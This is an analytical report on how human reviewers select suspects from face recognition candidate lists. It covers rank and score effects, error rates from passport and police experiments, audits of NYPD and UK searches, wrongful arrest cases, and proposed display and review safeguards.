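Fingerprint examiners declare far fewer false matches than people who review faces. Gibb and Riemen cite a large test in which US examiners made false identifications in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different fingers and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints of the same finger. At that false identification rate, an examiner would falsely identify someone on about 1.5 per cent of lists of 15 non-matching prints. The true figure for search results is probably higher, because the software selects close lookalikes. By comparison, passport reviewers raised false alarms on an estimated 53 per cent of lists that had only eight faces and did not include the true match.

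Fingerprint examiners can decline to decide. A review by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) describes a test in which 169 examiners compared pairs of prints. When both prints came from the same finger, the examiners judged the crime-scene print unusable for comparison 29.3 per cent of the time and called the result inconclusive another 33.5 per cent of the time. Passport reviewers had no such option, so a reviewer who only glanced at a true match low on the list and was unsure about it would have had to say that no one matched or pick someone else.

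Viewing order may matter less for a short list of faces than for a list of fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners check fine ridge detail one pair at a time, whereas a person can glance over eight faces on one screen in a few seconds and may not start with the first. On a list of 200 faces, the reviewer has to scroll, and the lower faces may get as little attention as the last prints in a fingerprint search.

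Reviewers could trust the ranking more with faces than with prints, however, because face recognition software puts the match first more often. In NIST's first test of searches with crime-scene prints, which AAAS summarises, the best system ranked the matching print first in only 66.7 per cent of 1,114 searches. The best face recognition software does so in about 99.9 per cent of searches with good portraits. A reviewer who has found the top face to be correct hundreds of times will find it hard to treat the next one as just another candidate.

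Many users of face searches also lack the training of fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. However, all 23 people in the fingerprint experiment were working examiners, so training does not necessarily prevent position effects.

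### What experiments with faces show

No published face experiment seems to have varied the true match's position in a list that reviewers believed was in rank order. The evidence comes from experiments with other designs, none of which isolates the effect of rank.

White and colleagues shuffled the candidates, so the passport experiments can't show whether trust in the ranking affects reviewers' choices. The order in which people looked at the faces could still have influenced their choices, but the reported accuracy is an average across all screen positions. Even a breakdown by position would not show which face each person looked at first.

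Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores on 149 American adults recruited online. Participants saw a surveillance image of a man who had supposedly committed an armed robbery, and three men supposedly picked out by face recognition software. The three images came from Google searches, so presumably none showed the robber. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber's from 1 to 7, then picked one of the men as the robber or answered that none of them was.

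| Place and score | Average similarity rating | People who picked this face | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 98 | 4.21 | 38 | 34.5% |
| Second, 90 | 3.58 | 35 | 31.8% |
| Third, 84 | 3.20 | 37 | 33.6% |

(The numbers of people follow from the published percentages.)

The face with the highest score received higher ratings, but participants did not pick it more often. Of the 149 participants, 110 picked a face, 37 answered "none of them" and two didn't answer. A false alarm rate of 74 per cent is very high for a list of three, especially as earlier participants had found most of the faces only moderately similar to the robber.

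The top score was always on the first face, so viewing order could have produced some or all of the difference in ratings that Stewart and Kukucka attribute to the scores. People might, for example, rate the first face generously and become stricter once they have something to compare it with. Randomly assigning the scores to the three positions would have separated the effect of score from the effect of order.

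Order and trust should both have favoured the first face, so despite this flaw, the even split in picks suggests that neither had a large effect here, unless one worked against the first face and cancelled out the other. With only 110 picks, however, the first face's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent, so the experiment can't rule out a preference of up to ten percentage points above an even third.

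Oddly, the ratings changed but the picks did not. A rough calculation that treats the three ratings as independent suggests that, with ratings this far apart, the first face would have received nearly half of the picks if everyone had picked the face they rated highest. Perhaps the score nudged people's ratings, but they looked at the faces again before accusing anyone. Many may also have taken little notice of the scores. In an attention check at the end, only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on six statements about what they had seen.

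The same people did respond to biographical information in a second task. Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one of three candidates as having committed similar crimes before, another as having been in prison at the time of the robbery and the third as having served in the Coast Guard. The candidate said to have committed similar crimes received 51.2 per cent of the picks, and the other two received 26.2 and 22.6 per cent. An experiment of this size can therefore detect a strong influence on picks.

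That doesn't prove a life story sways people more than a score does. The first task showed only White men and the second only Black men, while 69 per cent of the participants were White. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that people may be easier to influence when judging faces of another race, because they find such judgements harder.

Neither task included a list containing the true match. Each participant judged only one list with scores and had no experience with the supposed software. A reviewer who has used a product for years and seen it succeed may give its ranking much more weight than someone who has only read a number on a mocked-up screen.

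Experiments on single pairs of faces show that a computer's output can affect people's judgements. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), 376 volunteers rated the similarity of face pairs after learning of an earlier decision about whether the faces showed the same person, and this biased their judgements. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024), software helped people detect rare mismatches between two faces but could also bias them.

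When the software compares a pair of faces, however, it outputs a verdict of "same" or "different", which the person can accept or reject. A fixed-length candidate list only ranks the faces, so one is first even if none matches. Reviewers who understand this may give rank 1 less weight than a verdict of "same", while those who don't may treat the two as equivalent.

Reviewers don't always pick the first candidate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports that the examiner in the Robert Williams case picked the ninth of 243 candidates. That choice was still very near the top, since the chance of picking one of the top nine would have been under 4 per cent if all 243 faces had been equally likely to be picked. Resemblance to the searched image could explain the choice as easily as trust in the ranking or viewing order, and one wrongful arrest is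 weak evidence of what reviewers usually do.

### When favouring rank 1 makes sense

Favoring the rank 1 candidate can be reasonable. If the true match is usually at rank 1, a reviewer who ignores the ranking discards useful evidence. This argument depends on the prior odds, meaning how likely each answer is before the reviewer looks at the faces.

As an invented example, suppose an agency searches only for people who are in its database. The true match is at rank 1 in 80 per cent of searches, at rank 2 in 4 per cent, at ranks 3 to 8 in 6 per cent, and too low to make the list in the remaining 10 per cent. The prior odds that the match is at rank 1 rather than rank 2 are then 80 to 4, or 20 to 1.

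The reviewer's impression of each face changes these odds. Its strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more likely the impression would be if the face belonged to the right person than if it belonged to a stranger. For ranks 1 and 2:

odds of rank 1 over rank 2 = (*p*(1) ÷ *p*(2)) × (LR₁ ÷ LR₂)

Suppose the face at rank 2 looks better to the reviewer, with a likelihood ratio of 10 compared with 2 for the face at rank 1. The odds are 20 × 2 ÷ 10, or 4 to 1 in favour of rank 1. A reviewer who picked the second face because it looked better would usually be wrong.

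In this agency, someone who always picked rank 1 would find 80 per cent of the matches. Reviewers as accurate as those in the passport experiments, who couldn't see the ranking, would find about 44 per cent. When a match is almost certainly on the list, reviewers who can't see the ranking can therefore find fewer matches than someone who always picks the top candidate.

### Why the argument fails when the list has no match

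The ranking helps decide which candidate is the most likely match, but it doesn't show whether any of them is a match. If only some searches are for people in the database, the odds of rank 1 over rank 2 stay at 20 to 1, but the odds of rank 1 over the person not being in the database can fall sharply. The last column of the table shows the probability that rank 1 is the true match if comparing that face gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a match and the other faces provide no evidence either way.

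| Searches for people in the database | Match at rank 1 | Match at rank 2 | No match on the list | Chance that a promising rank-1 face is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 4% | 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 40% | 2% | 55% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 99.1% | 7% |

(The match is at ranks 3 to 8 in the remaining searches.)

When only one search in a hundred is for someone in the database, a promising face at rank 1 belongs to a stranger about 93 per cent of the time. A reviewer who always picked rank 1 would do even worse, finding eight matches and picking 992 strangers in 1,000 such searches.

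The signal detection model turns this into a rule for setting cut-offs. If *p*(0) is the chance that the list has no match, a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should consider the face at rank *r* only if its strength exceeds:

cut-off(*r*) = [ln(*p*(0) ÷ *p*(*r*)) + *d′*² ÷ 2] ÷ *d′*

If more than one face passes its cut-off, the reviewer should pick the one that passes by the largest margin. For the passport reviewers, whose *d′* was about 1.6, the cut-offs would be:

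| Searches for people in the database | Cut-off at rank 1 | Cut-off at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 5.7 |

The cut-off should be more lenient for the face at rank 1 than for the face at rank 2, by about 1.9 in both rows. But when matches are rare, even the lenient cut-off is far above the average strength of a true match, which is 1.6, so reviewers with this level of skill would make the fewest errors by almost never picking anyone. An agency that considers a missed fraud much worse than a false alarm would set lower cut-offs, but it would still need stricter ones for rare matches than for common ones.

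A reviewer can therefore favor rank 1 over the other candidates by the right amount and still pick it too often. This happens when the match is usually absent but the reviewer uses a cut-off suited to searches in which it is usually present.

A promising face at rank 1 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people accept close lookalikes more readily. If strangers at rank 1 look promising about 2.5 times as often as ordinary strangers, in line with the error rates that Edakoth and colleagues found, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4. The chances that the rank-1 face is the true match fall from 98, 87 and 7 per cent to 94, 73 and 3 per cent.

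Scores can provide some information that rank leaves out. *Next Generation Identification system*, a report on the FBI's fingerprint search software, found that the difference between the top two scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the correct print. A first candidate that scores far above the second is more likely to be the match than one that scores barely above it. Whether this indicator works as well for faces depends on the software and the photographs, and close relatives could both receive high scores.

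The prior odds that the rank 1 candidate is the true match also depend on the quality of the photograph. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that wrong results at rank 1 increase dramatically once probe images are blurred enough or low enough in resolution. A reviewer who has learned to trust rank 1 with clear portraits would then assume odds of 20 to 1 when the true odds might be 2 to 1.

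Laboratory benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how often the true match appears near the top of a list. The US forensic statistics centre CSAFE (2025) reported on blind tests in which fingerprint examiners handled test prints as if they were real cases. The correct source was in the top ten results for only 41.7 per cent of the prints searched, compared with the 53.4 per cent expected from the prints' quality.

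Without feedback, reviewers can't learn from their own work how often the first candidate is the true match. When nobody checks a rank 1 pick, it looks like another success for the software, so reviewers' trust in the ranking can grow whether or not it is justified.

Even with the right odds, the ranking can create problems if the reviewer's decision later serves as evidence. Stewart and Kukucka reject the argument that outside information can make forensic decisions more accurate. They object that investigators or a court may attribute the decision to the examiner's own expertise and count the same evidence twice.

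Suppose an expert reviewer is unsure about a face and picks it because it is at rank 1. A detective then learns that the software ranked the man first and that the reviewer agreed. The detective could easily take these as two independent findings, even though the reviewer's agreement came partly from the ranking. A detective looking for a lead may still do well to start with rank 1, as long as nobody later presents the reviewer's choice as independent confirmation.

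## How far the experiments represent real searches

White and colleagues used real passport photographs and tested working passport staff, but they still had to change the job to make it a test. Some of the changes probably raised the error rate and others lowered it. Police searches differ from the test more than passport checks do, because the probe image is often a still from a security camera and other people judge the case after the reviewer has picked a face.

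### Time pressure, fatigue and forced answers

Half the lists in the passport experiments contained a match, but few real lists do, because nearly all passport applicants are honest. Almost every face a reviewer picks at work is therefore wrong, even if the false alarm rate is no higher than in the test. Reviewers who seldom see a match may also be less willing to pick a face, which would lower false alarms and raise misses.

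Participants in both experiments had to hurry, with 18 seconds per list for staff and an average of 12 for students. A passport reviewer with 60 lists a day could take a minute over each and finish in an hour, so reviewers who use that extra time probably make fewer errors at work than in the test. But the best evidence that time helps comes from examiners comparing pairs of faces, and extra time may help ordinary reviewers less. Some reviewers may also hurry at work, since the face check is only a small part of processing an application.

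Fatigue probably made the test harder too. At 60 lists a day, the 180 lists that staff completed would be three days' work, and the students' 300 would be five.

Participants in the experiments faced no consequences for picking the wrong person. At work, a wrong pick delays an honest applicant and gives a specialist another file to read, so reviewers may require a closer resemblance before selecting a face. They would then make fewer false alarms than the participants did but miss more true matches.

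Participants also had to pick a face or answer "not here", while a reviewer at work can often call a face a possible match and leave the decision to someone else. In the signal detection model, the passport reviewers picked their strongest candidate whenever its strength exceeded about 1.3. If they could answer "unsure" for strengths between 1.3 and 2, and made a firm pick only above 2, firm false alarms in the model would fall from 53 to 17 per cent of match-absent lists, and firm hits from 49 to 33 per cent of match-present lists.

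The benefit of allowing unsure answers depends on how the agency treats them. Treating them all as picks returns the false alarm rate to 53 per cent, while treating them as "not here" loses a third of the matches reviewers used to find. In the passport office, a pick only sends the file to a specialist and was never a firm identification. Forcing reviewers to answer probably exaggerates error more for police work, where a cautious reviewer could decline to name anyone.

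### Passport photographs and camera stills

Passport applicants face the camera in even light, and White and colleagues also left out people with glasses or open mouths. Police often have much poorer images. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a Federation of American Scientists review of errors in face recognition, describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police identified from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

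Cuellar and colleagues measured how poor image quality affects face recognition software. They generated artificial faces, put 167 of them in a database and searched it with images that they had blurred, darkened, turned or reduced in resolution. About half the searches were for faces in the database. Heavy motion blur, high contrast, low brightness and low resolution all made the software miss many more true matches. Strangers' faces scored above the threshold most often when image quality was close to the original, and generally less often as quality fell, presumably because a degraded image scores lower against every face.

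A bad photograph tends to leave the reviewer with nobody to pick when the list is limited by score, but on a fixed-length list it can push the true match off and leave only the wrong people. These effects may be much larger or smaller in a real search, since a database of 167 faces contains few close lookalikes.

Psychologists cited by Cuellar and colleagues have shown that people also recognise faces less well when distance or low resolution hides detail. Camera stills therefore almost certainly increase errors in both the search and the review. Their effect on false alarms is harder to predict, because a reviewer who can't make out a face may answer "not here" or may find that several candidates seem to match the blurred image.

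Some probe images in real searches are worse than any in the experiments. British police inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), citing the Guardian. New York investigators reportedly searched with photographs of celebrities in place of a suspect, against department policy. The software then looks for people who resemble the celebrity, so the suspect appears on the list only if he closely resembles the celebrity too. Nearly every such list is therefore match-absent, and the search gives the reviewer no photograph of the suspect to compare with the candidates.

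The passport lists were harder than most police searches in one respect. Two-thirds of them showed children, adolescents and young adults, so a test with only adults would have given a slightly lower error rate.

### Novices and older software

Researchers often test students or online volunteers because agencies rarely release staff to take part. The error rates of these participants are probably close to those of ordinary reviewers, who did no better than untrained people on the passport lists. But they overstate how often examiners make mistakes, so an agency that has examiners review every list should expect a lower error rate than one that uses ordinary reviewers.

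The software that produced the passport lists is more than a decade old. Novices in Clothier and colleagues' study made more errors with a newer algorithm, so repeating the passport experiments with current software might produce more errors per list, even if the whole system found more matches.

### Checks after the selection

In the experiments, a reviewer's answer is final. In British searches of the national police database, a trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to examine it again and weigh the other evidence. Later checks can reduce the number of strangers who are harmed, but they don't change how often the first reviewer picks a stranger.

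The benefit of a second review depends on the share of wrong picks that the second person rejects. Suppose 100 match-absent lists produce 53 false alarms, as they did with the passport reviewers. If the second person rejects 80 per cent of the wrong picks, about 11 remain. If that person trusts the first reviewer and rejects only 10 per cent, about 48 remain. If the second person rejects 80 per cent but staff skip the check a third of the time, about 25 remain, more than twice as many as if staff always did it.

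Checks by eye are likely to be least reliable in the cases where agencies most need them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that software is often more accurate than people, so the software's errors tend to involve difficult faces that people can't judge well either. A second reviewer who looks at the same blurred still may make the same mistake. An alibi or a phone record is a better check because its reliability doesn't depend on the quality of the photograph.

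Bot Mutiny quotes British inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, a search with an image taken earlier. Some investigators acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

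### What audits of real searches count

On 17 November 2026, the Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) published a review of the department's face recognition policy. According to The Chief's article *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general's staff found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's surveillance law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

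The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review. These figures come from the news site Patch, as cited in *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) gives the number of unreviewed searches as 8,700.

These numbers describe how staff handled the searches, not how often anyone picked the wrong face. A supervisor reviewing a search might compare the faces again, or might only confirm that the search had a proper purpose. Checking only the purpose would not make a correct pick more likely.

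The experimental error rate is also not a sound basis for estimating errors in real searches. Multiplying 26,000 searches by the passport reviewers' false alarm rate of 53 per cent gives nearly 14,000 wrong selections a year, but the calculation is valid only if nobody the Intelligence Division searched for was in the database, its lists resembled the passport lists, and its staff had to answer yes or no within 18 seconds.

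The British figures are larger. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The figures come from an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. About 215,600 searches therefore returned a possible match, and about 75,700 did not.

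"Possible match" could mean a candidate that the software returned or a face that an operator judged to be the right person. CaraComp takes it to mean the software's candidates. On that reading, 26 per cent of searches returned nobody. Software that always lists a fixed number of candidates would return nobody only if it failed to process the image, so some forces may use a minimum score. If the figure counts operators' judgements, operators picked someone in about three out of four searches. On either reading, the figure does not measure how many of the faces belonged to the right person.

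The inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so an auditor could not trace every pick back to a candidate list. Cuellar and colleagues cite recent reviews that found limited evidence on how well face recognition works in policing.

The number of searches is also growing. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that UK police made more than 250,000 in 2024. The inspectorate had recommended that forces search the relevant databases before closing an investigation. A search at that stage is most likely in a case with few other leads, so the investigator would have little independent evidence to check a wrong pick against.

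An audit of selection errors would need to record the number of candidates on each list, the face the reviewer picked, if any, and its rank. Auditors would also need to establish who was in the probe image without relying on the search, and whether that person was in the database. Without these last two facts, they could not tell a hit from a false alarm or a correct rejection from a miss.

Even good records would leave many searches unresolved. Suppose an agency's reviewers make 400 picks, and investigators later confirm that 120 were right and 30 were wrong but never settle the other 250. The share of wrong picks could then be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if all the unresolved picks were right, to 70 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

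The Federation of American Scientists credits face recognition with 2,878 NYPD arrests in its first five years of use. Arrests are a poor substitute for confirmed identifications, because an arrest shows that officers believed they had the right person, which is also true of mistaken arrests.

### How police checked three picks

In the Robert Williams case, the examiner picked Williams's photograph, which was ninth on a list of 243 candidates. A list of eight would have left it out, although the examiner might then have picked someone else. The probe image was a poor surveillance still. The Federation of American Scientists prints it beside Williams's photograph and notes that people have a hard time telling whether the two show the same man.

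Detroit police then showed a security contractor a line-up that included his photograph, and she picked him. She had not witnessed the theft and knew the thief only from the video. Her choice rested on the same poor footage as the search, although it looked like a second piece of evidence.

Trevis Williams, who is not related to the Detroit case, was wrongly identified in a New York investigation of public lewdness in 2025. Amsterdam News (2025) reports that a woman picked his photograph from an array. Williams said that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case ended in a dismissal. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the inspector general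 to investigate, describes his case, and the 2026 review includes the letter.

An NYPD spokesperson told Amsterdam News that officers never make an arrest solely on the basis of face recognition. Because of the array, police could say the same about this arrest. His height was a much better check than the array, because a reviewer or witness can mistake one face for another, but an eight-inch difference is hard to dismiss. In Porcha Woodruff's case the check was equally simple, since she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not.

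A Kentucky lawsuit concerns whether a detective adequately checked a face recognition match. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective for allegedly relying on face recognition alone, although department policy treats a match only as a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing.

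In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects US officials from many lawsuits. The decision doesn't establish that Osorio's account is true.

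Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A warrant application that mentions only "a match" leaves out how the reviewer chose a face from the candidate list. A judge who knew that the reviewer had picked the ninth of 243 faces based on a blurred still would better understand how weak the identification was.

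The ruling concerns only a match with no corroboration. In the cases of Robert Williams and Trevis Williams, police could point to a witness who had picked the man's photograph. The same principle could have prevented those arrests only if a court had first asked whether such a witness was really independent of the search. The judge also attributed the conclusion to AI, but when the software returns a list, a person decides which candidate is the suspect.

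### Why known cases cannot yield an error rate

Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed face searches. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven in New York over five years.

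These counts can't all use the same criteria. The federation describes at least three cases from outside New York: Robert Williams, Woodruff and a Tennessee grandmother whom police accused of bank fraud in North Dakota. With the seven from New York, that makes at least ten, but the federation's total of documented cases is nine.

A wrong selection becomes a known case only if police arrest the person, the person can show they were innocent, the defence learns that police used a face search, and someone makes the case public. Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank, and Richard Dillon, the Florida man in the CBS report, said he was more than 300 miles from the scene. Someone who was at home alone nearby might never clear their name.

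With invented probabilities for each event, the same nine cases fit very different numbers of wrong selections:

| | If few cases surface | If many cases surface |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong pick leads to an arrest | 10% | 30% |
| The person can show their innocence | 50% | 80% |
| The defence learns of the face search | 50% | 80% |
| The case becomes public | 50% | 80% |
| Share of wrong picks that become known | 1.25% | 15% |
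| Wrong picks behind nine known cases | 720 | About 59 |

Calculating an error rate also requires the number of lists on which the error could have occurred. Legal Aid's seven cases and the NYPD's 2,878 arrests are a poor basis for calculating one. Their ratio is about one in 400, but the arrests date from the department's first five years with the software and the cases from the last five. Legal Aid also doesn't see every defendant, and the ratio leaves out wrong picks that investigators rejected before an arrest.

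Most of the known cases involve Black people. Reviewers or software may make more errors with Black faces, and Cuellar and colleagues found that photos of strangers often passed the software's match threshold more easily when the person in the probe image was Black, especially a Black woman. But police may also search for Black suspects more often, or be quicker to arrest them after a weak match. A list of arrests isn't enough to separate these causes, because it leaves out searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

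Researchers also cannot learn about misses from wrongful arrests. If a reviewer overlooks the true match and answers "not here", no innocent person goes to jail and no lawyer has reason to request the candidate list. Many misidentifications are equally hard to recognise afterwards. When police clear a man they arrested by mistake, they may never learn whether the real culprit's photograph was on the same list.

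## Ways of presenting and reviewing lists that might reduce wrong selections

An agency can change what reviewers see on the screen, or what happens after they pick a face, without replacing its software. Using tests to choose staff and pooling several people's judgments can also help, but neither changes the list. Most of the proposals below come from fingerprint work and eyewitness research, so there is little evidence on lists of faces.

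| Change | Error it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter list | False alarms and misidentifications | Lists of faces |
| Higher minimum score | False alarms | Tests of face software without reviewers |
| Hidden scores | Picks swayed by a high score | Lists of faces, with untrained people |
| Shuffled order | Over-picking the first face | Indirect, from fingerprint examiners |
| One face at a time | Picking the best of a bad list | Mostly eyewitness line-ups |
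| Warning that the match may be absent | False alarms | Eyewitness line-ups |
| Second reviewer who doesn't know the first pick | Any wrong selection | Routine use with fingerprints |
| Planted matches | Misses, by measuring them | Fingerprint casework |
| Known-innocent faces | Wrong selections that create a suspect | Line-ups of faces, with students |

### Shorter lists and higher minimum scores

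Shortening the list has the best support, since both inexperienced people and experienced reviewers did worse with 100 faces. It costs nothing to set up, but it removes any match ranked below the cutoff. An agency could limit that loss by showing eight faces first and letting the reviewer ask for more. The second batch would need extra care, because a reviewer who asks for it has already failed to find a match and may be inclined to guess.

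Raising the minimum score for candidates can leave the reviewer with an empty list, and so with no stranger to pick by mistake. British police tried this in 2024 but soon gave it up. Wilding and Boffey reported the dispute over the change in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned of a National Physical Laboratory finding that the software used to search the Police National Database suggested wrong people more often when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match to a level that greatly reduced this bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic"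 now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The higher threshold eliminated the candidate lists from 42 in every 100 searches. If those lists contained only strangers, and reviewers would have picked someone from half of them, as in the passport experiments, the threshold prevented about 21 wrong selections per 100 searches. If many contained the true match, the police lost real leads. The reported figures don't show how many of the possible matches were correct, so they can't show whether the forces were right.

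NPL's tests suggest that most of the lost lists contained only strangers. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests, the setting that police used returned the true match in over 99 per cent of searches for people in the database, compared with 91.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. Losing seven or eight true matches in every 100 can't explain a fall of three-quarters in the number of searches with a result. But NPL used good photographs, and true matches score lower on camera stills, so police probably lost a larger share of true matches than NPL did. The council may also have chosen a threshold other than 0.9. Police could measure the loss by taking cases they had solved by other means, rerunning the searches at both settings and counting how often the right person disappeared from the list.

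A low threshold also exposes some groups to more human error. NPL found significant differences by gender, skin colour and age at a threshold of 0.8, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. At certain settings, the software wrongly returned candidates for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, according to Wilding and Boffey. Even a reviewer who is equally good with every group would then pick more wrong people in searches for Black women, because more of those searches would return only wrong candidates.

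The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to CaraComp, 74 per cent of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026, which suggests that the threshold is not strict. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier. Police and crime commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

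### Hiding the scores and shuffling the faces

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious display leaves out biographical details such as arrest history, hides the similarity scores and puts the candidates in random order, so that reviewers can judge only by the faces.

They cite Gibb and Riemen as support from fingerprint work, but that support is tentative. Dutch fingerprint examiners can see the scores on a candidate list but not the names. Gibb and Riemen write that the Dutch police are considering removing the scores and shuffling the prints, and that the idea needs further research.

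Hiding scores might not change many picks. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, a high score raised a face's similarity rating but did not lead more people to pick it. Naser and colleagues tested the display more directly, in an experiment based on the Italian police's search system. They showed or hid similarity percentages, and presented the faces either together or one after another. They used untrained students to separate the effect of the display from that of professional skill, so trained examiners might respond differently.

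Shuffling has a larger drawback than hiding scores because it discards the ranking, which is useful evidence when the person is likely to be in the database. It also works poorly for long lists. If the software ranks the true match first on a list of 200, shuffling moves it to about 100th place on average. A reviewer whose attention fades would then miss matches that they would have seen immediately in the ranked list. This matters much less with eight faces on one screen.

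As a compromise, the reviewer could first see the shuffled faces without scores and record an answer. The software would then reveal the ranks and scores, and the reviewer could change the answer, with both answers kept on file. Stewart and Kukucka concede that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but it would make the influence of the scores visible. An agency could count how often its reviewers switched to the rank-1 face and, in cases that it later resolved, how often the switch was right.

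### One face at a time, and a warning that the match may be absent

Naser and colleagues explain that witnesses who see a whole line-up at once may assume it must include the culprit. Stewart and Kukucka therefore suggest showing candidates one at a time. The screen would display the probe image beside one candidate, and the reviewer would judge that pair before moving to the next.

Eyewitness experiments give this idea mixed support. In *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias*, witnesses identified the culprit in 30 per cent of line-ups that showed the faces together and 19 per cent of those that showed them one at a time. They identified an innocent suspect in 11 and 9 per cent, respectively. With equal numbers of line-ups with and without the culprit, witnesses would identify 2.7 culprits for every innocent suspect when the faces appeared together and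 2.1 when they appeared one at a time.

Those witnesses also picked more of the other faces in the line-up when they saw the faces one at a time. Police know that those people are innocent, so these mistakes harm nobody, but on a candidate list they would be wrong selections. However, the paper also cites meta-analyses in which witnesses who saw the faces one at a time were more likely to correctly reject a line-up that didn't include the culprit.

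A reviewer who can look back at the probe image may behave differently from a witness who relies on memory. Balsdon and colleagues had participants rate each face separately and then view all the faces together, a format that may suit reviewers better. It avoids the main danger of one-at-a-time viewing, that a reviewer accepts an early lookalike and never reaches the true match. But their study did not compare this format with the ordinary display, and a list of 200 would require 200 separate ratings.

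Stewart and Kukucka also recommend reminding users that the person they are looking for may not be on the list. A general reminder is easy to add to the screen, but it may not be enough. Yuen told participants that suspects might or might not be guilty and gave them a "no match" button, but they still picked a face from 59 per cent of the line-ups that had no match.

A warning also doesn't help reviewers tell two faces apart. If it works by making them stricter, they will miss more true matches. A more specific message might help them choose a sensible cut-off. A passport office could tell reviewers how many of last year's lists turned out to contain a match. Those who pick a face from every second list would probably learn that they do so too often.

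### A second reviewer who starts afresh

The Dutch fingerprint system that Gibb and Riemen describe splits the work on a case among different examiners. One examiner only launches the search. Another looks through the candidates and, on finding a possible match, sends it to a queue where two more examiners each make a full comparison without access to the other's work. The system removes nearly all case information, and examiners don't handle cases from their own region. If the two disagree, three others repeat the comparison and discuss it. If disagreement remains, the most cautious opinion stands. A difficult print can involve eight examiners.

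The system also guards against misses. If the first search finds nothing, the examiner marks up the print again and reruns the search. If that fails, another examiner repeats the process.

Even here, the second opinion isn't fully independent. The verifying examiners study the crime-scene print before they see any candidate, but they then receive only the print a colleague nominated, so they know that someone thought it might match. A stricter version for face recognition would give the second reviewer the whole list in a different order, without indicating which candidate the first reviewer chose.

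Suppose two people with the passport reviewers' error rates reviewed each list, and a selection was passed on only if both chose the same face. When the person being searched for was not on the list, one reviewer would pick a stranger 53 per cent of the time. Two reviewers would agree on a stranger about 4 per cent of the time if their errors were unrelated and no stranger stood out. If a single lookalike attracted all the wrong picks, they would agree on that person about 28 per cent of the time. The rate would be higher if the same lists misled both reviewers.

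The rule would also reject many true matches. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated, both would find the match on only 24 per cent of match-present lists, compared with 49 per cent for a single reviewer. The agency could send disagreements to an examiner instead of dropping them, but the two reviewers would disagree on about three-quarters of match-absent lists. Blind review of the whole list is therefore more practical when reviewers are already fairly accurate, or in the few cases where a pick could lead to an arrest.

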